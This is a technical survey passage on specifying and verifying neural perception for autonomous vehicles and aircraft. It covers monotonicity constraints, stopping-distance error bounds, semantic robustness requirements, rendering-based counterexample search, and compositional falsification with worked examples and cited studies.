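Koklev found that monotonicity constraints on three of eight inputs reduced ranking accuracy by an average of 0.1% on a dataset with more than 800,000 training loans. On a dataset of about 7,400 Polish companies, constraints on 41 of 64 inputs reduced it by an average of 2.4% and increased the error in the predicted probabilities by 12.9%. A lender that only ranks applicants might accept the 2.4% reduction, but one that uses the probabilities to set interest rates would see a larger loss of accuracy.

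Koklev left inputs unconstrained when the evidence about their direction was mixed, so these prices do not cover constraints that point the wrong way.

Tan cites a loss of less than 0.0017 in AUC for neural networks on artificial data. A small loss is unsurprising there because the true relationships were monotone. On real credit card data, a competing tree-based model scored about 0.01 higher, out of a maximum of 1, when it could use the month-to-month variation in customers' delinquency and risk measures. This gives some idea of what a lender loses by excluding useful information that is not monotone.

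### From a stopping distance to a bound on the network

A camera network's inputs have no useful order, but its output may be a distance, which is ordered. A requirement on the whole car can then provide both the direction and the number.

Suppose that a car travels at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle and can brake at 8 metres per second squared. There is a delay of 0.3 seconds before the brakes act. The distance it needs is:

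20² / (2 × 8) + 20 × 0.3 = 25 + 6 = 31 metres

The controller triggers the brakes when the network's estimate of the distance falls to 35 metres. Let e be the amount by which the network overestimates the distance, and suppose that e stays the same during the approach. The true distance when braking is triggered is then 35 − e, and the car avoids a collision if:

35 − e > 31, which means e < 4

If the network overestimates by 3 metres, the car stops 1 metre before the obstacle. If it overestimates by 5 metres, the car hits it. If it underestimates by 10 metres, the car brakes early and stops with 14 metres to spare. If the car is safe at one value of the error e, it is also safe at any lower value. Safety is therefore monotone in the error, and a one-sided bound is enough. The estimate must not exceed the true distance by 4 metres or more.

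This specification applies to the network alone, and it needs no order on pixels and no definition of "obstacle" beyond the one already in the system's requirement. Whether an overestimate or an underestimate is safe depends on what the network's output means. *Over-estimation guarantees for Surrogate Neural Networks for Braking Distance Estimation* (Ducoffe, 2022), from Airbus, considers small networks that stand in for a much more computationally demanding physical model of an aircraft's braking. The network estimates how much runway the aircraft needs, so an overestimate is the safe error.

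The 4 metres also depend on the rest of the car. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 6 metres per second squared, it needs about 39 metres to stop, so even a perfect estimate would trigger the brakes too late. The engineers would have to raise the 35-metre threshold or lower the speed.

A network that always returned zero would satisfy the one-sided bound, but the car would brake all the time. Suppose that the engineers add a rule against needless braking: at this speed, the car must not brake for an obstacle more than 50 metres away. Then 35 − e must be at most 50, so e must be at least −15. Together the two rules require:

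−15 ≤ e < 4

For an obstacle 40 metres away, the network may return anything from 25 metres to just under 44. The rule against collisions is easier to satisfy when e is low, and the rule against needless braking is easier to satisfy when e is high, so the combined requirement is no longer monotone. It sets a range of allowed outputs for each true distance, which is a simple perception contract.

The range can also be empty. If the engineers prohibited braking at more than 30 metres, e would have to be at least 5 to avoid needless braking and less than 4 to avoid a collision. No network could satisfy both, because the car needs 31 metres to stop.

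### When the whole system is monotone

Monotonicity can also make the whole system easier to verify. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, study systems in which a higher state and a higher input always lead to a higher next state:

x ≤ y and u ≤ v ⇒ F(x, u) ≤ F(y, v)

Here x and y are states, u and v are external inputs, and F gives the next state. Road traffic is an example, with the number of cars on each road as the state. Suppose also that adding cars to an unsafe state never makes it safe. If the heaviest starting traffic and inflow never lead to an unsafe state, no lighter traffic can either.

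Alavi and colleagues use monotonicity to replace a search through all states with checks at the boundaries of a limited number of regions. They certified a simulated traffic network with 1,000 state variables and an oscillator network with 13,659, where competing methods failed to converge or ran out of memory. Their proofs assume that the system is monotone, which engineers have to justify from its physics or design because the method does not establish it from simulations.

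Strict monotonicity is often too strong a requirement for a braking car with a camera. *Monotonic Safety for Scalable and Data-Efficient Probabilistic Safety Analysis* (Cleaveland, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2021) instead orders states by their chance of remaining safe. For emergency braking, it assumes that starting further from the obstacle or at a lower speed never lowers this chance. These assumptions apply to the whole car, including its network, controller and brakes.

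The assumptions reduce the number of possibilities a verifier must consider. Cleaveland and colleagues divide distance and speed into intervals, and each combination becomes one state of a simplified model. Because an interval contains many exact values, a single state can lead to several next states. Suppose the car could next be 95 to 100 metres or 100 to 105 metres from the obstacle, at the same speed. The method deletes the second possibility because the car is assumed to be safer there. If the assumptions hold, the deletion doesn't change the lowest possible chance of safety. It made the calculation about ten times faster for the car, and up to a hundred times faster for a system that controls water tanks.

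The order can be something other than "more is safer". For example, Cleaveland and colleagues assume that a tank becomes safer as its level approaches the middle, because it must neither run dry nor overflow.

All of these assumptions can fail. In one simplified example, a car travels at 11 metres per second and its network detects the obstacle more reliably at short range. The car has a 31.5% chance of avoiding a collision if it starts 13 metres away, but only 29.6% if it starts 14 metres away. In another, the car brakes hard if it is 11 metres or less from the obstacle and gently if it is farther away, and the network has a 50% chance of detecting the obstacle each second. Starting 20 metres away, the car avoids a collision 50% of the time at 9 metres per second, but only 34% of the time at 8. The faster car is 11 metres away when it next has a chance to brake, so it brakes hard, while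 the slower car is still 12 metres away and brakes gently.

Cleaveland and colleagues also tested the assumptions on a version of the braking model small enough to check exhaustively. The order held fully for 15 of the 17 pairs of states that the method had used. Because of the other two, the shortened calculation gave a minimum safety probability of 99.0% instead of the correct 98.6%. For a small water tank, it gave 30.3% instead of 26.1%. Both errors are dangerous because they make each system look safer than it is.

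The full-size braking model did not have this problem in practice. Twenty of 300 simulated drives ended in a crash, and the shortened calculation predicted a lower chance of safety than the simulations showed. This result is reassuring for the simulated conditions, but it does not replace the missing proof. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) later addressed changing conditions by giving each error probability a range and estimating how likely a new environment is to fall within those ranges.

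Cleaveland and colleagues suspect that the order fails mainly near boundaries where the controller's braking or the network's detection rate changes. The stopping-distance example has no such boundary, because the car has only one level of braking and the error stays constant. If the engineers added a stage of gentle braking, they would have to check again that a lower estimate is always safer before relying on a one-sided bound.

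## When is semantic robustness a meaningful requirement?

Pixels have no useful order, but pictures can still resemble each other, and a network should not give very different answers for two pictures of nearly the same scene. Local pixel robustness, which allows only tiny changes to one picture, is the simplest version of this idea. In the 2021 talk, Seshia showed a picture of a street sign that a network labelled "bird house" after somebody altered its pixels, and asked three questions about such errors:

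1. Can the alteration occur in the network's real environment?
2. What about large changes to the pixels that leave the scene equivalent?
3. How does the error affect the system that contains the network?

Whether the alteration can occur depends partly on whether anyone is attacking the system. Someone who can tamper with the camera's signal might adjust 1.8 million numbers one by one to mislead a particular network, but fog does not alter an image this way. In *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning*, Seshia, Jha and Dreossi (2020) therefore consider arbitrary alterations worth studying for security, but they give priority to changes that arise naturally where the network is used and to errors that make the whole system fail.

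A car's colour illustrates the second question. Repainting a red car blue can change thousands of pixel values by 150 or more, but the earlier pixel robustness example allowed a change of only 2. The requirement therefore does not cover the repainted car, although any driver would treat the two cars alike. Raising the limit to 150 would not help, because it would also include a plain grey picture, which is within 128 of every possible picture. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) similarly points out that a limit large enough to include a night-time picture also includes pictures that no camera could take.

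### From pixels to scenes

Semantic robustness compares scenes instead of pixels. It uses a semantic feature space, in which each point describes a scene by meaningful quantities, such as the positions and colours of vehicles, the weather and the camera's angle. A renderer R turns a scene description s into a picture R(s). R can be a graphics program or a model of a real camera. Seshia and colleagues define global semantic robustness as:

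for all s, s′:  s ≈ s′ ⇒ f(R(s)) ≈ f(R(s′))

Semantic robustness requires a network to produce similar outputs for similar scenes. Seshia and colleagues deliberately leave similarity undefined for both scenes and outputs, because researchers had done little work on semantic feature spaces by 2018.

Semantic invariance is a related property that groups inputs into classes and requires exactly the same output for every input in a class. For example, a network that reports only whether a picture contains a car should give the same answer wherever the car appears, even if it moves from the left edge to the right. Semantic robustness covers only small changes to the scene, but it can allow the output to change slightly.

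Invariance is appropriate for features that don't affect the correct output, so the choice of features depends on what the network outputs. If the network also draws a box around the car, the box has to move with the car, so invariance to position would be a mistake. Invariance to colour would still make sense.

### The constant-function trap

Suppose a network labels the car ahead "near" if it is at most 40 metres away, and "far" otherwise. Two scenes count as similar if they differ only in the distance to that car, by no more than half a metre. Engineers require similar scenes to get the same label.

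If the network correctly answers "near" at 10 metres, it must also answer "near" at 10.5 metres, then at 11, and so on. After 180 steps the car is 100 metres away, and the network must still answer "near". The same happens whenever a chain of small steps connects two scenes:

s₀ ≈ s₁ ≈ … ≈ sₙ ⇒ f(R(s₀)) = f(R(s₁)) = … = f(R(sₙ))

If such chains connect all the scenes in the space, only a network that always gives the same answer can meet the requirement. A perfect network violates it at 40 metres.

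Global pixel robustness has a similar problem, but one can object that many of the pictures along the chain are meaningless. That objection does not apply to semantic robustness, because every step is an ordinary scene. Whole-number features do not necessarily break the chain either. The number of pedestrians in view jumps from zero to one, but a pedestrian can step out from behind a parked van a centimetre at a time.

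### Repairing the requirement

If the output is a number, engineers can allow it to change a little. Suppose that the network estimates the distance in metres, and that its estimates for similar scenes may differ by up to δ. With δ = 0.3, the estimate can rise by at most 54 metres over the 180 steps. The true distance rises by 90 metres, so an accurate network would fail. The tolerance must be at least 0.5 metres, which is how much the true answer changes in one step. If each estimate may also be wrong by up to 2 metres, one could be 2 metres too low and the next 2 metres too high:

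δ = 0.5 + 2 + 2 = 4.5 metres

Engineers can also allow a tolerance in the labels by treating some confusions as harmless, such as calling a lorry a bus. *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* extends verification to the "semantic consistency" of a classifier's labels. But tolerating similar labels may not be enough to avoid the problem, because a series of small changes can also turn an image of a lorry into one of an empty road.

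Engineers could also repair the requirement by exempting a zone around the boundary between labels. It would then require equal labels only when both distances are below 35 metres or both are above 45 metres. No half-metre step crosses this gap, so a chain of such steps no longer forces all distances to have the same label. Inside the zone the network may output either label, so the rest of the car must be safe with both.

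The stopping-distance example shows how wide the zone can be. That car needed 31 metres to stop and was not allowed to brake for an obstacle more than 50 metres away. If its labels are correct outside the zone and it brakes at the first "near" label, it will brake when the obstacle is between 45 and 35 metres away and obey both rules. A zone that extended down to 30 metres would let it brake too late.

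Engineers can also choose particular scenes and compare only their neighbours with them. For a chosen scene s₀, the requirement is:

for all s:  s ≈ s₀ ⇒ f(R(s)) ≈ f(R(s₀))

This version covers only scenes close to the chosen ones, and engineers still need to choose those scenes carefully. If they choose one at 39.8 metres and another at 40.2 metres, and both get the correct label, the network would have to give a car at 40 metres two different labels to meet the requirement.

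A network that gives the same answer for every input satisfies all these versions of the requirement, so engineers need a separate requirement that the answers be correct.

### Searching for failures through a renderer

Jain, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving Neural Networks by Generating Semantic Counterexamples through Differentiable Rendering*, searched for violations around chosen scenes. A differentiable renderer is one that lets a program calculate how each pixel changes when a scene feature changes slightly. The program multiplies this by the effect of each pixel on the network's score:

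effect of a feature on the score = sum over all pixels of (effect of the feature on the pixel × effect of the pixel on the score)

The result shows which way to change the scene to make the correct label less likely. The program takes a step in that direction, renders the new scene and repeats. Attacks designed for pixels can therefore work on scenes.

Jain and colleagues rendered 3D models of 12 kinds of object, including aeroplanes, buses and skateboards, and trained a VGG-16 classifier to recognise them. They then altered each of 3,670 test scenes in five steps, changing the camera's angle and the object's exact shape. The most effective of their three attacks reduced accuracy from 98.6% to 48.5%. Accuracy fell from 97% to zero on buses, but only from 99.9% to 88% on aeroplanes. Changing the camera's angle alone reduced overall accuracy to 54.3%, changing the shape alone reduced it to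 89.2%, and changing the lighting had no effect.

Jain and colleagues sampled five camera angles for each object and kept the most misleading one. When the camera could turn by up to about 43 degrees, accuracy fell to 27.4%, lower than under any of the three attacks. With a limit of about 17 degrees, accuracy was 75.7%. The network's apparent robustness therefore depends heavily on how large a turn counts as "similar".

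Jain and colleagues showed altered pictures to 30 people to check that the alterations had not changed the true answer, and the participants named the object correctly 98% of the time. They rated the pictures' realism at 6.35 out of 10 on average, so it is less clear that a camera would encounter such views.

Jain and colleagues also retrained the classifier on altered pictures, which raised its accuracy on the most effective attack's pictures to 95%, but that attack had targeted the original network. When they attacked the retrained network on a smaller test set, its accuracy was 87.9%. Results for a second classifier, ResNet-50, varied much more. After retraining, its accuracy under new attacks ranged from 33% to 86%, depending on which attacks they used for training and testing.

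In another experiment, Jain and colleagues tested a network that had to find vehicles in simulated street scenes. Its detection and location score stayed above 98% when they changed the colour, weather, foliage, position, rotation or shape separately, but fell from 99.4% to 65.9% when they changed position, rotation and shape together. Testing one feature at a time would have missed this failure, as with the COMPAS network that wrongly predicted lower risks for people with more convictions.

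Moving a vehicle also changes the correct answer, so Jain and colleagues kept the movements small enough to reuse the original bounding boxes. If they had moved the vehicles further without updating the boxes, they would have penalised a network for correctly locating the vehicles in their new positions.

Neither experiment connected the network to a car, so Seshia's question about the effect on the system remained unanswered. Jain and colleagues left testing in a control loop to future work.

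### How much change do people tolerate?

To set their frost requirement, Hu and colleagues showed each picture to five people for a fifth of a second and asked whether it contained a car. They then sorted the altered pictures by visible damage and put the limit where people's accuracy fell significantly below their accuracy on the originals.

People tolerated blur up to 0.98 on the damage scale, but colour changes only up to 0.48. The limit for frost fell from 0.84 to 0.61 on a dataset of much lower-resolution images. Engineers who use a different kind of image therefore need a new experiment.

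None of the 13 classifiers met the requirements with 95% confidence, although some came close. ResNet-50 correctly classified 99.5% of the original pictures and 99.1% of those with added noise. Another classifier's accuracy dropped from 99.4% to 91.3% when the contrast changed.

Human tolerance of a change to a picture is good evidence that the true answer has not changed, because if people still see a car, the label should still be "car". It is weaker evidence of what a system needs. A car takes many pictures during one approach, so a fall in accuracy from 99.5% to 99.1% may be harmless if the extra errors are scattered among many drives, but the car may crash if they all occur during the same foggy approach. The damage scale also cannot measure how far a camera has turned or a car has moved, though it suits changes such as noise, blur and contrast.

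### Fog, night and low sun

Ghalan and colleagues derived a tolerance from the car instead. They trained small networks to steer a simulated car at a constant 20 mph in CARLA, a driving simulator. The lane is 3.5 metres wide and the car 2.164 metres, so a centred car has 0.668 metres to spare on each side. A steady steering error e moves the car sideways by:

y = v²T² / (2L) × e

Here v is the speed (8.94 metres per second), L is the distance between the front and rear axles (3.005 metres), and T is how long the error lasts. Ghalan and colleagues estimated T as 1.85 seconds from drives on a simulated highway, then used the same value for a main road in a town. Setting y to 0.668 metres gives a maximum error of about 0.84 degrees.

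At regular points along each road, they rendered one picture in clear weather and another in fog, at night or in low sun, from exactly the same camera position. They defined the pictures in between as blends of strength k:

x(k) = x_clear + k × (x_changed − x_clear), with k from 0 to 1

A verifier then calculated bounds on the network's steering for every strength between 0 and 1. This checks robustness around chosen scenes, with an output tolerance based on the lane width. Because the verifier compares each steering output with the same network's output in clear weather, it does not show that the network steers well in clear weather, which Ghalan and colleagues tested by driving.

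They compared the tolerance with the average steering deviation along the road, because a brief error that soon reverses does not carry the car out of its lane. When they had used the single worst picture, the check rejected networks that drove well. With the average, the verifier and the simulated drives agreed in ten of twelve cases:

| Road and training | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|
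| Highway, clear weather only | Stayed in lane, verified | Left lane, not verified | Left lane, not verified |
| Highway, all conditions | Stayed in lane, verified | Stayed in lane, verified | Stayed in lane, verified |
| Main road, clear weather only | Left lane, not verified | Left lane, not verified | Left lane, not verified |
| Main road, all conditions | Stayed in lane, not verified | Stayed in lane, not verified | Stayed in lane, verified |

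The two disagreements arise because the verifier let the strength of the fog or darkness vary independently at 133 points along the main road. The worst combinations exceeded the tolerance by 18% in fog and 21% at night, but no single strength applied to the whole road exceeded it. Fog can be patchy, but night does not darken a road in patches a few metres long, so a failure that requires such patches of darkness is a poor reason to reject the network.

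Checking intermediate strengths revealed deviations above the tolerance that tests at full strength would miss. On the main road, the network trained only in clear weather had an average deviation of 69% of the tolerance in full fog and 37% in full low sun. At intermediate strengths, the deviation reached 101% in fog and 187% in low sun.

Ghalan and colleagues use these figures to explain why the car left its lane in both conditions. But the car left its lane at full strength, where the average deviation was within the tolerance, so the intermediate strengths cannot be the cause. One possible explanation is that errors to the left at one bend cancelled errors to the right at another. Another is that, once the car drifted, its camera captured views missing from the recorded pictures. Ghalan and colleagues have not yet driven the car at the intermediate strengths.

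### Can rendered pictures replace real ones?

In this experiment, a picture halfway between day and night is made by blending the pixels of a day picture and a night picture, so it may not match what a camera would see at dusk. For example, the simulated car's headlights are on at night, so the blend shows them at half strength. The verifier's result is correct for the blends but may not apply to real dusk.

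Ghalan and colleagues first tried a standard equation for fog. It reproduced the simulator's foggy images fairly well, accounting for about 85% of the variation in the road area. But the network reacted far more strongly to the equation's fog than to the simulator's, so they abandoned the equation as a substitute despite the visual resemblance. The simulator's fog is itself a substitute for real fog, and they did not test the networks on a real road.

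Paired real photographs can differ in more than the weather. ACDC, a collection of driving photographs taken in bad conditions, pairs each one with a clear view of the same place. But the two come from separate drives, so the camera's position and the surrounding traffic also differ.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) also finds that simple equations often cannot describe changes in weather, and uses a second neural network to model them. The resulting guarantee covers only the conditions that the second network can generate, so if that network has learned to produce unrealistically thin fog, the guarantee will not extend to thicker fog.

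The evidence is more encouraging when the aim is to compare networks. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) tested vision methods trained on ordinary street scenes and found that their average performance on artificially damaged pictures correlated very strongly with their performance on ACDC. It concludes that artificial damage is a reliable substitute for real conditions. The correlation may be enough for choosing the better of two networks, but it could be strong even if every network did much worse in real fog than in artificial fog. An engineer who has to keep a steering error below 0.84 degrees also needs to know how large the error is.

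For changes of viewpoint, researchers can build the scene from photographs. *Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses scenes made of up to 750,000 soft coloured blobs, called Gaussian splats, which a program can construct from camera images. Given a range of camera positions and angles, the method calculates lower and upper limits for each pixel's colour. One example covers every picture of a toy bulldozer as the camera shifts sideways by 10 centimetres.

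The calculation is hard mainly because nearer blobs hide those behind them, and their order can change as the camera moves. If the calculation lets several blobs of different colours be in front at once, their colours add up and the pixel may appear white. Li and colleagues reduce this problem by calculating separately for each pair of blobs whether one is in front of the other.

A second paper by Ji, Li and colleagues, *Abstract Rendering* (2025), passes such limits on to a neural network, so that a verifier can check the network's output for the whole range of views. The limits may also allow pictures that no camera position would produce, so a network could fail the check without failing on any real view. A successful proof covers every view of the reconstructed scene but does not account for errors in the reconstruction.

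### Who decides which scenes are similar?

To define semantic robustness, someone has to decide whether moving a pedestrian by a metre is a bigger change than lowering the sun by five degrees. Jain and colleagues doubt that a single distance measure can cover features as different as position, weather and background, and such a measure would also have to match human perception. In their experiments, three people chose a separate step size for each feature by looking at the rendered images.

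Hu and colleagues were more systematic in choosing which image changes to test. They started from a published checklist of hazards for computer vision and matched changes to its entries. This makes their choice easier to question, because reviewers can see which hazards on the checklist were not tested. Hu and colleagues still tested only eight changes, partly because experiments with people cost money.

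Visual resemblance can also be the wrong measure of similarity. If a pedestrian steps one metre from the pavement into the road, the image barely changes, but the car may have to brake. Repainting the vehicle ahead changes many more pixels but should not affect how the car drives. Developers who choose the measure themselves can make a network look robust by allowing only tiny changes in the features it handles badly. They can also make the requirement impossible to meet by treating the pedestrian's two positions as equivalent.

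In Dreossi and colleagues' formalization of robustness, developers have to state which altered inputs are allowed, how far they may be from the original, and how much the output must change to count as a failure. The definition doesn't settle these choices, but a reviewer can dispute each one separately.

One problem with leaving features out of the space is that a search misses failures that depend on them, as in the braking tests by Bennaceur and colleagues. The street scenes used by Jain and colleagues contained no pedestrians, and Ghalan and colleagues left out rain because the simulator renders it with random variation. The Berkeley group's braking study described each picture with just three numbers.

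The other problem arises when the description omits a feature that affects the correct answer. Suppose engineers describe real photographs by listing vehicles but not pedestrians. Two photographs could then have identical descriptions even though only one shows a child in the road. The network would have to give similar outputs for both, so a network that detected the child would violate the requirement.

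### When the requirement fits the system

Semantic robustness is a meaningful requirement if the true answer stays the same, the change can occur where the system operates, and the tolerance matches what the rest of the system can absorb. When the true answer is a number that changes slightly, the tolerance has to include that change. These conditions lead to different requirements for different changes:

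| Change | Does the true answer stay the same? | Can it occur? | Reasonable requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody repaints the car ahead | Yes | Yes | The same output for any colour |
| The car ahead moves half a metre further away | No, the distance rises by 0.5 metres | Yes | The estimate may change by 0.5 metres plus an allowance for error |
| A pedestrian steps into the road | No, the car may have to brake | Yes | No robustness requirement, because the output should change |
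| Fog thickens along the whole road | Yes, for the correct steering | Yes | An average steering deviation of at most 0.84 degrees |
| Night comes and goes every few metres | Yes | No | None |

The figure of 0.84 degrees applies only to that car in that lane at 20 mph. Sideways movement grows with the square of the speed, so at 40 mph the limit would be a quarter as large, about 0.21 degrees, for an error that lasted equally long. A network that deviated by half a degree in fog would meet the requirement at 20 mph and violate it at 40 mph, even if it received the same pictures.

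## How does a system requirement show which network errors matter?

A steering error of half a degree can be harmless at 20 mph but dangerous at 40 mph, so engineers cannot tell which errors matter by studying the network alone. They also cannot test the whole car on every possible image. Compositional falsification, which Dreossi and colleagues introduced in 2017 and extended in a 2019 journal article, uses the car's requirement to narrow the search for errors that matter.

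### Two imaginary networks

The method has five steps:

1. Replace the real network with an imaginary one that is always right. Simulate the car from many starting speeds and distances, and record where it meets its requirement.
2. Do the same with an imaginary network that is always wrong.
3. Keep the starting conditions that are safe with the always-right network and unsafe with the always-wrong one. These form the region of uncertainty.
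4. Search for pictures of those situations that the real network misclassifies.
5. Run the whole car, with the real network, on the misclassified pictures and check the requirement.

Write U⁺ for the starting conditions that are safe with the always-right network, and U⁻ for those that are safe with the always-wrong one. Then:

region of uncertainty = U⁺ minus U⁻

The first three steps take little computation because neither imaginary network needs a picture. The simulator tracks whether there is an obstacle ahead, so it can supply the right or wrong answer directly. In the braking example, the search covers two numbers, speed and distance, instead of 1.8 million pixel values.

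If the car crashes from a given starting point even with the always-right network, a better network would not help. Engineers have to improve the brakes or the controller, or accept that nothing could prevent the crash. If the car is safe even with the always-wrong network, the method assumes that the network's errors do not matter from that starting point.

A misclassified picture may prove harmless when the whole car runs. If it does, the tool updates the region and searches again.

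### The simulated braking car

Dreossi and colleagues applied all five steps to the car whose radar measures distance over the last 30 metres. The car started at a speed of 0 to 40 mph and a distance of 0 to 60 metres from a stationary vehicle.

For the picture search, they took a desert road with one car on it and varied the car's sideways position, its distance and the brightness. They tested two ready-made image classifiers, AlexNet and Inception-v3, on 1,000 evenly spread combinations, then used the results to estimate where else each network would fail. Out of 300 random test pictures, these estimates were wrong for about 9% with AlexNet and 17% with Inception-v3. AlexNet tended to recognise cars on either side of the road and miss cars in the middle.

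The requirement was that the distance to the vehicle never fall to zero, so the STL robustness score of a run is the smallest distance reached, in metres, and a negative score means a crash. These are the reported scores for candidates in the region of uncertainty, tested with AlexNet:

| Starting speed | Starting distance | Robustness score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 40 m | −24.60 | Collision |
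| 27 mph | 45 m | −23.86 | Collision |
| 31 mph | 56 m | −24.38 | Collision |
| 24 mph | 35 m | 7.40 | No collision |
| 25 mph | 45 m | 7.67 | No collision |
| 28 mph | 50 m | 9.93 | No collision |

A real car cannot end up 24.6 metres past the vehicle it has hit, so the simulation evidently let the car drive through it. The size of a negative score is therefore a poor measure of the crash's severity, which depends mostly on the speed at impact.

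To check that the network's error had caused a collision, Dreossi and colleagues moved the leading vehicle from the middle of the picture to the right. AlexNet then recognised it, and the score for the run at 27 mph and 45 metres rose from −23.86 to 9.09.

The three runs without a collision show that an error inside the region can be harmless. The region contains situations where constant errors would cause a crash, but the real network may be wrong about one picture and right about the next.

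Inception-v3 made an isolated error on a picture of a car 4.88 metres away. The controller relies on radar at that distance, so the error had no effect. The controlled car still crashed from 4.88 metres at every starting speed of 4 mph or more, regardless of the network's output.

The region of uncertainty also depends on the controller and brakes. At 25 mph, a car with the brakes and 0.3-second delay from the stopping-distance example would need about 11 metres to stop. That is well within the radar's 30 metres, so the car would not need the camera. The paper does not explain why the simulated car did. Engineers might be able to remove some of the dangerous errors without retraining the network, by making the controller brake harder on radar alone.

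### The car and the cow

The 2019 article adds a second car, in a driving simulator made by the online school Udacity. The car steers along a fixed route and brakes when a small network detects a cow in the camera picture. Dreossi and colleagues trained the network on 800 road pictures, and it correctly classified 95% of the 200 others they used for validation.

They then varied the cow's sideways position by up to 4 metres, turned it around and changed the strength of red in the picture. The network's errors included one cluster of similar scenes and a single error surrounded by correct answers. When they ran the car on the misclassified pictures, it hit the cow in most runs.

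An accuracy of 95% means about ten errors in 200 pictures, whether those errors are scattered or all involve a cow standing at a certain angle. In the second case, the car may miss the same cow in one picture after another as it approaches.

This study tests only part of the method, because it searches directly for misclassified pictures without using the two imaginary networks. The evidence for the region of uncertainty comes from the first car.

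### A guide to searching

The method finds specific crashes and shows where to look for more. It does not prove that the car is safe, and Dreossi and colleagues write that nobody can expect such a proof for systems with complicated physics and parts that cannot be inspected.

The region shows where the network's answers may matter, but not how many errors the car can tolerate there or in what order they can occur. As the 2018 survey by Seshia and colleagues points out, the region is not a specification of the network either.

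Dreossi and colleagues sketch a way to prove the requirement. A verifier would have to prove it for the simplified cars wherever they are safe, and then cover every point in the region of uncertainty. This would work only if the region contained every situation in which the network's errors can cause a crash.

### Can a network do worse than always being wrong?

Subtracting U⁻ assumes that if the car is safe with a network that is always right and with one that is always wrong, it is safe with any network in between. A small invented example shows how this assumption can fail.

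A car travels at 20 metres per second towards a stationary vehicle 100 metres away. It needs 31 metres to stop, and its camera takes two pictures per second. Radar sometimes reacts to bridges and metal signs, so the controller follows two rules:

- Brake if the network reports an obstacle in three pictures in a row.
- If radar registers an object but the network reports nothing in four pictures in a row, treat the camera as broken and brake on radar alone.

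| Network's answers | What the controller does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | Brakes after the third picture, 80 m away | Stops with 49 m to spare |
| Always wrong | Brakes after the fourth picture, 70 m away | Stops with 39 m to spare |
| Right and wrong by turns | Never brakes | Hits the vehicle at full speed |

A network that is right half the time does more harm here than one that is never right, because its correct answers prevent the rule from catching the fault. The starting point is safe with both imaginary networks, so the method removes it from the region of uncertainty and never searches at that point.

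Intermittent errors are common. *Albireo* (2026), which describes a system for detecting objects in video, calls them "detector flicker". A visible object goes undetected in one frame because of blur or a change in light. If the tracking software drops the object at once and then waits for several new detections before reporting it again, one miss can hide the object for several frames.

Changing answers also played a part in a fatal crash. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but its label for her changed repeatedly between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". At each change the software discarded the record of her earlier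 positions, so it could not work out that she was crossing. It predicted a bicycle in the car's path only 1.2 seconds before impact.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to watch the road. It also reports that Uber has since changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes. While the label stayed "vehicle", the software wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would travel along the next lane, so the crash does not show that a constant wrong label would have been safer.

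### When the two extremes are enough

For a car approaching a real obstacle, the always-wrong network is the worst possible one if three conditions hold:

1. The controller reacts only to the current situation and the current answer, and a report of an obstacle never makes it brake less.
2. Braking harder never leaves the car closer to the obstacle or faster a moment later.
3. If one car is no closer and no faster than another, and both networks give the same answer, it is still no closer and no faster a moment later.

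The worst case is a run in which the network never detects the obstacle. In any other run from the same starting distance and speed, the car receives some correct answers and brakes at least as hard at each step as it would have without them. It is therefore never closer to the obstacle, or moving faster, than the car whose network is always wrong. If the car with the always-wrong network stops in time, the car in every other run does too.

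The invented example violates the first condition because its controller uses information from earlier pictures. A controller with two levels of braking can violate the third, as in Cleaveland and colleagues' example, where a slower car brakes gently and is more likely to crash. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* relies on the similar assumption that an action that keeps a riskier state safe also keeps a less risky one safe.

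The first condition is easy to check for some controllers. Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Check Your Blind Spots*, define a class of braking controllers in which each detected object demands a certain amount of braking and the car obeys the largest demand:

action = braking level for the largest demand among all detected objects

Detecting another object can raise the largest demand but never lower it. If the demands depend only on the current scene, the controller meets the first condition. The other two conditions concern how the car moves over time, so engineers have to check them separately.

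"Always wrong" is also clear only when there are two possible answers. A network's distance estimate can be too high or too low, by 1 metre or by 50, so engineers would have to decide which error is worst before they could simulate it.

Engineers who cannot establish the three conditions can leave out the always-wrong network, as Dreossi and colleagues allow. The region of uncertainty then includes every situation that is safe with a perfect network. The search takes longer but no longer skips situations like the one in the invented example.

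Another option is to test patterns of errors. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) considers a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The car's tracking software loses the vehicle after nine missed detections in a row, and five more lead to a crash. Fourteen misses scattered over a long drive would therefore be harmless. *The missing link* suggests estimating the risk by inserting errors of a given kind at random into simulated drives and counting the crashes.

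### VerifAI and Scenic

The Berkeley group later built general tools for this kind of search. *VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) presents a toolkit that generates situations, simulates the whole system in each and uses the results to guide further tests. Users can describe the situations in Scenic, a programming language for specifying what may appear in a scene and how likely it is.

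Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, used both on TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway. A network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading from a camera picture, and a conventional controller then steers. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline.

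The Scenic program chose a time between 6 am and 6 pm, one of six cloud types, an amount of rain and a starting position. The aircraft could start up to 8 metres from the centreline and point up to 30 degrees away from it. Fremont and colleagues therefore relaxed the requirement so that the aircraft had to come within 1.5 metres of the centreline in the first 10 seconds and stay there for the rest of the 30-second run.

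In more than 4,000 simulated runs, the aircraft met this requirement only 55.2% of the time, and it left the runway in 9.1% of runs. It did badly in the early morning and where another runway crossed its own. It also behaved erratically on clear afternoons because its own shadow moved across the picture. Fremont and colleagues confirmed this by switching off shadows in the simulator, which stopped the erratic behaviour.

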